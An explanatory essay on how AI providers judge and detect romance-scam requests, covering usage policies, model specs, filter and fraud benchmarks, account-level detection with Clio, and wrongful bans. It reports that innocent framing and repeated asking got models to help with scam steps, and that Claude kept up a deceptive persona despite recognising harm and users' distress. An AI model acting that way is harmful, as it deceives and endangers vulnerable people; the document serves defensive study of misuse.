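Narrow wording helps users who try to obey the rules. A developer who can't tell whether a dating coach is allowed may give up on it, while a scammer doesn't care. Vague rules also make mistakes hard to contest. Almost everyone has softened a refusal or praised a bad present, so if OpenAI closed someone's account for "deceit", they could hardly deny ever using ChatGPT to mislead anyone and could only ask for leniency. The penalty can be severe too. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photographs.

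Examples can make a rule clearer without making it weaker. Meta's fraud policy for Facebook bans counterfeit currency but exempts Monopoly money, and it bans trading in personal details unless they belong to a fictional character. A moderator can apply these exceptions in seconds, and a user can cite them in an appeal. Google's policy is less precise. Under it, the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. This should help a novelist or a bank that trains its staff with fake scam messages, but it doesn't guarantee them an exception.

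*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports 69 prohibited uses in Anthropic's policy at the time, 46 in OpenAI's and 12 in Perplexity's, and cautions that the number alone doesn't determine a policy's strength. Banning "romance scams" would add little to a policy that already bans scams, but a sentence confirming that people may ask for help with their own love letters would tell users something new.

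Broad wording is easier to justify for "fraud" and "scams" than for "deceit". Honest people very rarely commit fraud or run scams, so a tight definition would mostly help those who do, but deceit is common in ordinary courtship. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent has better wording. It refers to deceiving others "for financial gain or manipulation", which excludes the white lie about a scarf but covers both the invented hospital bill and the man who lies about love to get sex. Providers could combine that condition with a few examples of permitted help, such as ghostwriting an apology or writing a scammer's letter for a novel. Some scammers would read the examples and claim to be novelists, but they can already do that, and the examples wouldn't require the model to accept the claim.

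## What a single request can reveal

When someone asks for a scammer's letter and says it is for a novel, the model has to answer within seconds and usually can't find out whether the novel exists. It has the request, the earlier conversation, the deployer's system prompt and sometimes notes from previous chats. Tests suggest that models and content filters can judge a request from this material fairly well when it describes a crime, but very poorly when it asks for something ordinary, such as a warm reply to a man who burned his dinner.

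### How providers want a model to decide

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Unlike the usage policy, which sets rules for users, the spec sets rules for the model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

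Faithfulness to intent favours writing the reply about the burnt dinner, because the shy woman plainly wants one. Two other values protect the man who will read it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. But a joke about cereal doesn't make theft foreseeable, so these values give the model no reason to refuse.

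The new spec also has a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what a person intends. If a user spent the morning asking how to move a dating match's savings into a trading app, the model should take that into account when the user asks for a love letter in the afternoon. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the guidance also warns against reading too much into a user's history.

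According to Mowshowitz, under the spec, the model should respond to a request that is still unclear by covering more than one reading if it can, asking for clarification, or offering a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, such as someone writing an angry email they may regret. The model can raise the concern, but OpenAI doesn't want it to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. So the model shouldn't make the shy woman's reply plainer just because it thinks she would be happier sounding like herself.

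Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Romance requests are hard because often nothing in them supports either answer.

Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, therefore suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. The best response depends on how severe the harm could be as well as how many senders have bad intentions. Claude should refuse some high-risk tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, and help with some low-risk tasks even if most senders mean harm.

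If a thousand people sent the burnt-dinner request, nearly all of them would be dating, and a scammer among them would gain only one pleasant sentence, so the model should write the reply. A request for a message that says, "The exchange has frozen your account. Pay 12 percent tax and you can withdraw everything," is different because hardly anyone has an honest reason to send that to a real person. The people who request it honestly are mostly novelists and fraud trainers, who can explain what they are doing, so the model should refuse unless the context supports an explanation like theirs.

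The model can't tell whether one user is honest, so this exercise has it consider the effects of a general rule instead. But the model has to guess how many of the thousand are scammers, and the exercise covers only one reply at a time. A scam worker may need two hundred pleasant sentences to gain a target's trust, and each would be acceptable when judged alone.

Published guidance also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. In April 2025, for instance, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's spec prohibits. An earlier version of that spec, *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledges that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk and calls the spec "just one component" of the company's safety strategy.

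### Answers between yes and no

Suppose a user writes, "Tell Helen I'm stuck at Istanbul airport, my card is blocked and I need $900 for a new ticket." The model could write the message, refuse, or first ask a question such as "Is this happening to you now, and what has your bank said?" A stranded traveller would answer and get a better message, while a novelist would explain that Helen is a character.

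Questions help the model serve honest users better, but they don't do much to expose scammers, who can lie in reply. They do make a scammer invent more details, which may contradict something earlier in the conversation, but scam compounds that share prompts could also share good answers to a chatbot's questions. Questions can also be insulting, and someone who wants a joke about cereal shouldn't have to prove that she likes the man it's for.

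Another option is to help without the false claim. This works when the user has revealed which claim is false. If the user adds, "I'm actually at home, but she won't lend me money for rent," the model can write an honest request for help with the rent. This approach is much less useful against a scam worker who asks for an affectionate good-morning message that mentions profits from gold. If the model leaves out the gold, the worker can add a sentence about it himself, and he still gets the affectionate part, which he may have found harder to write.

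The model can also add a warning, but only the person who asked will see it. A warning helps if Helen pastes the message from Istanbul into a chatbot and asks for a loving reply. The model should then point out that the story resembles a common scam and suggest that she call him on a number she already knows before sending any money.

A warning attached to a scammer's script doesn't protect the target, because the scammer can easily delete it. In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write fraudulent messages for a test. Some messages included a note that they simulated fraud for training purposes, and the researchers deleted these notes to make the test realistic.

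In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked an "uncensored" model, one retrained to remove its safeguards, for realistic backstories for the dating profiles in a romance scam. The response was ready to use and included the advice that "the key to creating a believable profile is to be authentic and honest".

### Three filters and a thousand conversations

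A provider or deployer can also run a content filter alongside the model. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They couldn't ethically send victims' real chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write four types of conversation, 250 of each. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included only contact and trust-building. The tax scams were short and threatening. In the e-commerce scams, the scammer pretended to have overpaid and demanded the difference back. The fourth type was ordinary chats.

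Each filter examined one turn at a time, and the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any turn set the filter off.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting conversations, apparently its best result, but every flag was for a wrong reason. In one case, it classed a friendly line about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The researchers therefore reported that the filters detected 0.0 percent of romance-baiting conversations, even though they flagged some.

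Their results also include a column headed "FPR", which is 100 percent for all three filters on romance-baiting. FPR normally means false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a filter flags by mistake, but here it means the share of flags that were wrong. For example, Llama Guard flagged 189 e-commerce scams, and its FPR of 2.65 percent means five of those flags were mistaken.

The reasons for the 47 flags were poor, and the flags may reflect the length of the romance-baiting conversations. Each conversation had at least 210 turns, and a single mistake was enough to flag it, so an error about once in a thousand turns would produce a figure close to 18.8 percent. The same tool flagged only one ordinary chat, but if the ordinary chats were shorter, it had fewer chances to make a mistake. A filter that misclassifies teasing as harassment would also flag the shy woman.

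OpenAI's and Google's tools screen mainly for toxic or harmful language, not fraud, so their failure is unsurprising. They also missed every tax scam. Llama Guard's result is more informative because its categories include non-violent crimes and it caught nearly all the tax scams, yet it flagged none of the courtships.

These filters are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer ones. The conversations were also synthetic, though three experts on romance-baiting checked 40 percent of them. Most importantly, the test stopped before extraction. Llama Guard might well have caught a demand for a withdrawal fee, since it caught most of the e-commerce scams, which also involved pressure to pay.

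Gressel and colleagues recommend filters that follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. They could work on a chatbot that talks to targets directly, like the receptionist in Date Bait, because much of the courtship is in one conversation. They would work less well on a worker who opens a new chat for each message he wants translated.

### Recognising a scam and refusing to write one

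Models are much better at spotting fraud when someone shows them a fraudulent message and asks for advice. Fraud-R1 tests this with 8,564 messages in English and Chinese, covering fake jobs, phishing, impersonation, fraudulent services and online relationships. In one message, a supposed lover says an uncle in the housing department has found a "priority portal", and asks for part of the target's social security and bank account numbers.

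If the model replies with a question, the next message makes the story more credible. Later messages add a deadline, then an emotional appeal. The model passes if it identifies the fraud, and fails if it treats the story as true or still hasn't identified the fraud after four rounds.

On the relationship scams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every case when it acted as an adviser, and GPT-4o passed 97 percent. When the researchers told the models to play the person receiving the messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 92 percent and GPT-4o's to 72 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 83 to 28 percent. Much newer models have replaced all three, so the size of these drops is only of historical interest, but the pattern suggests that giving a model a character to play can make it less careful.

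Fraud-R1 tests whether a model can protect a target who consults it, so these scores don't show whether the model would refuse to help a scammer. A model that recognises fraud reliably may still write it for someone who gives a good reason. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fraudulent messages in Fraud-R1, and GPT-4.1 wrote the tax scams in the filter test. The researchers needed these examples for legitimate work, but a scammer could claim to be doing the same.

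Fraud-R1's cases are also easier to judge than trust-building messages in one respect, because Yang and colleagues removed every case whose fraudulent intent wasn't clear, such as a job advertisement that might have been a trap or just badly written. That is sensible in a test that needs right answers, but it excludes most of what a low-level scam worker writes.

*FraudShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, works on the same principle. It lists four kinds of wording that fraudsters commonly use: urgency, suspicious details such as odd web addresses, requests for sensitive data, and claims of authority. The software has a model pick out suspicious words, link each to one of these tactics, and rate its confidence in the link. It then discards the weak links, tags the remaining words in the text, and returns the tagged text to the model with the reasons. This raised success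 rates on Fraud-R1 by an average of about 24 percent for models giving advice and 47 percent for models playing a role.

FraudShield would tag little in a reminder to have lunch on time. It might tag more in an honest letter from the man who lost his job and needs £300 for the rent, because he says he needs the money soon. Urgent requests for money fit the extraction stage of a romance scam better than the other two stages, but they also fit real emergencies.

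### Asking for a scam in twelve steps

Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the help models give would-be criminals. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote prompts for a romance scam, an identity theft and a fraud in which the criminal poses as a chief executive. Each test was a sequence of twelve prompts, two for each of six steps: planning, researching targets, creating false identities, approaching and deceiving people, avoiding detection, and expanding the operation.

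The researchers wrote two versions of each sequence, one that stated the criminal purpose openly and one that asked for the same information but gave an innocent reason, such as preparing a presentation on security. They also varied the supposed criminal's technical skill and tried some simple "jailbreaks", instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards. They collected 20,088 graded responses from 14 models.

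GPT-4.1 graded the answers on two scales from 1 to 6. One measured how ready the material was to use, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something a criminal could use immediately. The other measured how far the answer went beyond an ordinary web search. On the first scale, GPT-4.1's scores matched those of human experts fairly well, though less closely than the experts' scores matched each other.

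Most responses weren't much use to a criminal. On readiness, 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6 percent scored 4 or more. On information, 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2. The uncensored models were more dangerous, with 22.5 percent of their responses ready to use. Providers can therefore do only so much by making their own models stricter, since anyone with a suitable computer can run an uncensored model.

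Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points for readiness and 1.20 for information, while the simple jailbreaks had almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 for readiness when the prompts were openly criminal and 2.03 when they weren't.

The effect was smaller for romance scams than for identity theft. When the purpose was explicit, models refused the identity-theft prompts almost completely, with an average readiness score of 1.17, but were slightly more willing to help with a romance scam, at 1.46. Mai and colleagues suggest that the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear when the subject is social manipulation. For example, a request to make someone feel special looks less suspicious than a request to exploit a security flaw.

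The same model could also give different answers to the same prompt, so a scammer who is refused may get an answer by asking again. In the chief-executive scenario, one model refused a technical question after writing that the conversation's "progression strongly indicates malicious intent". In another run, it supplied the details and commented that they could serve good or bad purposes.

The study's overall conclusion, that models offered limited help without more sophisticated jailbreaking, applies to someone who wants to learn how to run a scam. Workers in compounds mostly want help with wording. A charming answer about a burnt dinner would score badly as criminal advice, since it contains no information that a web search couldn't provide, but it would still do part of a worker's job. The tests also used fixed prompts and models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models could do better or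 worse.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a much better filter would have trouble with the base rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 requests for a romantic message comes from a scammer, and that a filter catches 90 percent of scammers' requests while wrongly flagging 2 percent of honest ones. This filter would perform far better than any of the three did on romance-baiting.

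Out of a million requests, 1,000 come from scammers, and the filter catches 900 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 999,000 honest requests, or 19,980. Only 900 of the 20,880 flagged requests, or 4.3 percent, therefore come from scammers. If the provider refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 22 honest ones for each scam request it stopped.

The general formula, where b is the base rate, c the share of scam requests caught and w the share of honest requests wrongly flagged, is:

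share of flags that are right = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

Catching more scammers hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the filter caught every scammer but still flagged 2 percent of honest requests, 4.8 percent of its flags would be correct. Flagging fewer honest requests helps much more. If the filter flagged only 0.1 percent of them and still caught 90 percent of scammers, about 47 percent of its flags would be correct.

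The base rate also depends on the kind of request. Suppose that one in ten people who ask for a message about a frozen investment account is a scammer. If the original filter still wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest requests, 83 percent of the requests it flagged would come from scammers. A provider can therefore reasonably be much stricter about frozen accounts than about flirting.

A flag that is right 4.3 percent of the time is a poor reason to refuse a request, especially since a wrong refusal can harm an honest user. It could still justify a closer look, because evidence from the rest of the account might make a scam much more or less likely.

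### The texts that give a scam away

Some requests reveal a scam by themselves, such as a request for a message to several targets at once: "Write this for Mark, Steven and Paul. For Mark I'm from Leeds, for Steven I'm from Lyon, and Paul thinks I'm a widow." An honest person might date three men at once, but wouldn't tell each of them a different life story.

An invented investment can also suggest fraud. A user might ask for a character who is affectionate, lives in Singapore and has an uncle with inside knowledge of the gold market, and then ask for replies in her voice to a real man's messages. The flirtation, the character and the uncle could each belong in a short story. The real man's messages make fiction a much less likely explanation, though a novelist might be imitating a chat.

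A fee to release money is the clearest sign of fraud, because a real investment firm would rarely need an affectionate message asking for one. The model still has to work out whether the user is the scammer or the target, since a target may paste in the same demand and ask for a translation. The direction of the translation can help, because a target wants to read the message in his own language, while a scammer wants to send it in someone else's. If the user is the target, the model can translate the message and warn him not to pay.

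These texts often come only once the target trusts the scammer, or never reach the chatbot. The senior staff who extract the money may write their own messages or use a different account. A fake trading site can display the demand for a fee without anyone typing it. The worker can also use a separate chat for each target, so no single conversation includes Mark, Steven and Paul.

One sign of fraud can appear in the first few days of contact, while scam workers are still finding out whether a target has money. If a user asks for a charming way to find out how much a new match has in savings, the model could write a charming message that doesn't ask about savings, since honest people seldom need to know that before a first date. But a scam worker can easily write "Have you ever invested?" without help, then give the chatbot only the target's answer and ask for a warm reply.

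## What an account or a network of accounts can reveal

A scam worker who asks only for warm replies may never type anything suspicious, but he needs many replies for many different men. A provider can notice this by examining everything an account has sent or by comparing several accounts. It can also use payment details, sign-up records and reports from other companies.

### A dating network run on Claude

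The Chinese studio that filled its dating apps with AI profiles would have been very hard to catch from any one conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which labels the case GTG-15001, reports that the studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and run most of the characters on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. That averages at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day, which is fewer than many new couples would exchange.

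Three quarters of the profiles that a user in the United States swiped through were Claude personas, and the user could not tell which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users refilled by buying coins in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

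The remaining profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They were there mainly to make the apps look genuine, since someone who has seen one match live on video has less reason to doubt the others. They hardly had to write anything, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

Anthropic found that the system prompt read like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and that neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Nothing in a conversation showed that the man had paid to send his last message, or that the app had told him every profile was human. The order never to admit to being automated looks damning only in hindsight, because an honest companion app might also tell its character to stay in role and put the AI notice in its interface, as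 Anthropic's policy allows.

Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the reply continued in persona anyway, including in some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. This is harder to excuse than the failure to spot the fraud, because the model had no information about how the app made its money, but the users' messages showed that they were ill or desperate. Even the operator of an honest companion app would want its character to break persona then.

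The studio's activity as a whole was much easier to interpret. An honest companion app may well have thousands of characters, but it wouldn't need software that tracks which customers suspect they are talking to a bot. Anthropic also describes developer documents for a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. It doesn't explain how it got these documents or what first drew its attention to the studio, but it probably helped that a company building its product with Claude sends Anthropic its software plans as well as its flirtatious messages.

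### A Telegram bot for romance scammers

Anthropic calls the studio a "cousin" of an operation it had described a year earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) identifies that operation as a Telegram bot that offered several companies' AI models to romance scammers. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" (emotionally intelligent) and had over 10,000 users a month. It was mostly in Chinese and supported scams targeting people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

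Anthropic learned about the bot from an independent researcher. The lead probably came from Frank on Fraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, a blog post about a free Telegram bot with over 81,000 members, because Anthropic's report links to it. The report's lower user count is compatible with that figure, since people can join a Telegram channel and never use it.

Everyone in the channel could see what the others asked for, and Frank on Fraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces some of the requests. One user wanted a picture to show that he had been in hospital. Another wanted an English translation of a Chinese message to a man called Peter. The sender wrote that they missed talking with Peter, warned that too little rest would raise his blood pressure, called his daughter beautiful, and looked forward to going to the supermarket together. Frank on Fraud concludes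 that scammers use AI much as everyone else does.

No sensible model would refuse to translate the message to Peter. The message looks sinister only because the sender posted it in a channel for scammers, near a request for a fake hospital photo. Anthropic would have seen only the requests that the bot's operator passed on to Claude. Thousands of compliments and translations for unrelated people might also come from an honest translation service, so understandably, an outsider who could read the advertising noticed the problem first.

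### Signs that connect accounts to a scam

Some evidence comes from account details rather than from what users write. A new account may share a payment card, device or network address with accounts the provider has already banned. In October 2024, a North Korean hacking group created four Claude accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before the group had sent any requests. The group then abandoned the other two. It had used network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported.

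Other signs appear only when a provider compares many conversations. Most people who want help with flirting are writing as themselves to a handful of matches. A scam compound may use the same Elena persona to write to forty men, or five accounts may each give her the same childhood and the same uncle who trades gold. A companion app may also use one character with thousands of people, but its users know the character is fictional.

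Translation requests can also reveal a scam compound, which translates messages to and from dozens of targets and always writes as the same few personas. A couple without a common language may translate in both directions for years, but only between the two of them.

Staff administration is stronger evidence of fraud because nobody needs it to conduct a romance. A novelist might invent one page of a scam compound's accounts, but wouldn't update the staff fines every day. OpenAI found records of staff fines in the Poipet network, alongside dating personas and recruitment advertisements, which together left few innocent explanations.

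Accounts can also resemble each other in how they phrase their requests. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts for what they were doing together, although no single conversation broke the usage policy.

### How Clio finds patterns

Clio, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, lets staff search for such patterns without reading millions of conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, Claude notes a few facts about each conversation, such as the topic and the task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. For the burnt-dinner request, Claude might write "help the user reply to a dating match".

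The software then turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. Claude gives each group a title and summary, again without private details. Finally, the system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that staff can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

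Clio further protects privacy by discarding any group with too few accounts or conversations, because a rare topic might point to a particular person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that is too small. Claude also checks the finished summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the finished groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to repeat it often.

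These results don't guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. But its guarantee covers only a single conversation. Someone who has consulted a chatbot throughout a long love affair may have hundreds, and *Urania* leaves protecting them all together to future research.

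Clio has one clear advantage against romance scams, because translation is one of the things scam workers ask for most. Anthropic found that its existing filters sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and that Clio caught these conversations.

The main weakness of grouping conversations by subject is that the shy woman and the scam worker would probably end up in the same group, with a harmless title such as "Write replies to dating matches". Staff would need some other reason to examine that group, such as sudden growth or an unexpected mix of languages. A group called "Record fines for employees who miss their chat targets" would attract attention much sooner.

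If a group of conversations seems to break the rules, Anthropic's enforcement staff can look up the accounts behind it and review them individually. The company limits who may do this, and when it introduced Clio it said that it didn't use the results for automatic bans. The privacy protections therefore apply mainly to the search, and a person may read the messages in a group once it looks suspicious.

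### How leads pass between companies

A chatbot provider can read drafts but usually can't see whether anyone sent them. A messaging service knows which accounts write to strangers, an app store knows who publishes an app, and a bank can see the victim's transfers. Each company may have only a small part of the evidence, so a provider can learn more from an outside tip than from another month of chat logs.

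A tip from WhatsApp started the Poipet investigation. After banning the accounts, OpenAI passed further evidence to other companies and the authorities. Meta also found activity on its own platform related to the case OpenAI described in February 2025.

The dating studio had divided its work among several companies' models, so none of the companies could see the whole operation. One model suggested replies for the gig workers, rated faces for attractiveness and checked photos and voices, while another edited the profile pictures. Anthropic shared what it knew with the companies behind those models. It told Apple and Google about the app publishers and how they had got past store reviews, and it published the studio's web domains and app names so that others could check for them.

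Companies have to handle tips from one another carefully, because a wrong one can spread. If a messaging service closes an account on the advice of a chatbot provider, the provider must not treat the closure as confirmation that it was right. Otherwise, the user would be banned from both services based on one piece of evidence.

### How signs add up

The hypothetical filter in the previous section flagged 20,880 of a million romantic requests, and only 900 of those flagged, or 4.3 percent, came from scammers. Suppose that each flagged request came from a different account, and that the provider now checks whether each account sends affectionate messages to more than 20 people. If 60 percent of the scammers do this but only 3 percent of the honest users do, the behavior is 20 times as common among scammers. The check would then find 540 scammers and 599 honest users, so 47 percent of the accounts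 it finds would belong to scammers.

Suppose the provider also checks whether the account shares a payment card with one it has banned, and this sign too applies to 60 percent of scammers and 3 percent of honest users. If the two signs are independent, 95 percent of the accounts that show both belong to scammers.

| Accounts | Scammers | Honest users | Share that are scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
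| Also write to more than 20 people | 540 | 599 | 47% |
| Also share a card with a banned account | 324 | 18 | 95% |

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of scammers for every honest user:

odds after a sign = odds before it × (share of scammers who show it ÷ share of honest users who show it)

The odds start at 900 scammers to 19,980 honest users, or about 0.045. One sign that multiplies the odds by 20 raises them to 0.9, and a second raises them to 18, which means 18 scammers for each honest user. A tip from WhatsApp also raises the odds. If half of the accounts that WhatsApp reports belong to scammers, the odds start at 1, and a single sign of this strength raises the scammers' share to 95 percent.

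With this improvement, however, the provider catches only 324 of the original 1,000 scammers. It would also ban 18 honest people if it closed every account that showed both signs.

A second sign adds less information when it tends to occur with the first. Suppose that instead of checking payment cards, the provider checks whether the account translates messages in both directions. A translator at an international dating agency does this for her job, which also involves handling affectionate messages for more than 20 people. If 30 percent of honest users who write to that many people also translate in both directions, instead of 3 percent, 180 honest users remain alongside the 324 scammers. Scammers then make up 64 percent of the remaining users, instead of 95 percent.

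Someone who writes to forty people will also send a lot of messages, so a provider that already knows about the forty people learns almost nothing from a high message count. Treating the two as separate evidence would largely count the same fact twice. A shared payment card or a record of staff fines is more useful evidence because it has little to do with how sociable the user is.

All these rates are invented. A provider can estimate the real ones only from scammers it has already identified, who may have been more careless than the rest. It may therefore overestimate how common a sign is among scammers and be too confident about the accounts it bans.

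### What a ban doesn't stop

A provider often can't tell who is using an account. The dating studio got access to Claude through Chinese resellers, which pass on requests from many customers. In a separate biology case, Anthropic found that more than a dozen unrelated customers had used one reseller's account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A provider can learn little about any one customer from such an account's history. Anthropic often shuts down resellers' accounts for other kinds of abuse. This can stop a scam that no one has identified, but it also cuts off uninvolved customers.

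Banned users also come back. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to people affiliated with Alibaba, who were using Claude's answers to train other models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Few scam gangs have Alibaba's resources, but any gang that gets a new account starts with a clean record. The provider then has to link the new account to old ones or wait for new evidence.

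Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations, so it has no history to examine. Anthropic reports that some state-linked researchers abused such agreements. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but if nobody keeps the messages, investigators can't later discover that the same woman told forty men about her uncle.

Open-weight models such as Llama are even harder to police because people run them on their own computers, so there is no account to close. A gang doesn't need the most capable model to write good-morning messages, and the dating studio was already using a small one to suggest its gig workers' replies. If OpenAI or Anthropic bans a scammer, he may therefore switch to another company's model, where the original provider can no longer monitor him.

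Bans are still useful. A gang that loses its accounts has to replace them and may get a worse chatbot, and some of its targets notice that the conversation has changed. The provider can also help other companies find the gang, as Anthropic did by publishing the studio's domains. That information may hurt a gang with many alternatives more than the ban does.

Account-level detection is also slow. At the rate Anthropic measured in April, Claude was handling almost 170,000 messages a day for the studio, so another week of investigation would have meant more than a million more. Acting immediately on the first suspicious account would have spared some users, but it might have left most of the network running. A provider can reduce this problem by limiting how many messages a suspicious account may send while it investigates.

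### Reading love letters to catch scammers

A provider can only find out that someone is using an account to write to forty men as one woman by comparing the messages. Software can do most of this work, but it has to process honest users' apologies, quarrels and sexual worries too. It also analyses messages from people who never agreed to the provider's terms, such as a man telling his match that he burned his dinner.

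Authorities can also obtain records, but only those the provider has kept. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the first half of 2026 and 620 requests for other kinds of data, a tiny number for a service with over a billion users.

The same arithmetic shows when it would be reasonable for staff to read someone's messages. If they read the messages of every account that the imaginary filter flagged, about 22 of every 23 people affected would be honest, compared with about one in 19 if they waited for both further signs. Checks on payment cards and sign-up details reveal much less about a person's private life, so it makes sense to start with those and read conversations only when several independent signs point to fraud.

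Some honest people will still look like scammers. The agency translator may handle letters for forty couples from an office that shares one internet connection and one company card. If a coworker's account is banned for an unrelated reason, hers will be linked to it. A matchmaker, a romance novelist with several books in progress, or a paid chatter could have similar problems.

The translator's account differs from a scammer's in that each client has a name and life story that stay the same from one recipient to the next. The recipients usually know that a translator is involved, and the clients' messages don't pitch investments, such as gold tips from an uncle with inside knowledge. A provider can also ask her to explain, since an investigator, unlike a model, can wait a day for a reply and check that the agency exists. Scammers can invent an agency, but that takes more work than claiming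 to be a novelist.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The number of bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to about 11 percent.

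These bans cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so romance scams may account for very few of them. The reversals amount to 0.4 percent of the bans, but this isn't the error rate, because only about 3.5 percent of the banned accounts led to an appeal. Someone who created a thousand throwaway accounts is unlikely to appeal every ban, and an honest user may not know how to appeal or may give up. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

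The European Commission says that online platforms in the European Union reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Many of those decisions concerned a single post, so they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot provider should reverse bans, but they show that many people can be right to complain about automated moderation.

OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes separate tables for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the tables count some warnings as suspensions. A user who received a warning and kept chatting could therefore be counted with users who lost access.

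OpenAI reported on its status page that a fault had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly, and that it had restored them. In October 2026 it banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after he used its models to study the software in his own Samsung television. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days. The researcher was well known and his case had caused an outcry online. The shy woman would have to rely on the ordinary appeals process, and she might not want to publish her love messages to prove her innocence.

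Links between accounts can also lead to mistakes that are hard for users to contest. In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained of sudden bans, including some with $200-a-month subscriptions. According to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), some said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts because OpenAI's system had linked those accounts to banned ones. OpenAI's support team directed people to the appeals form and didn't explain the bans.

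EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the complaints as unverified, and some users may have broken the rules. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) mentions a possible crackdown on resold access but calls this speculation. Nothing suggests the bans were about romance scams, but a provider that hunts for scam networks uses the same kind of links between accounts. A person told only that her account is "connected" to another can't easily show that it isn't.

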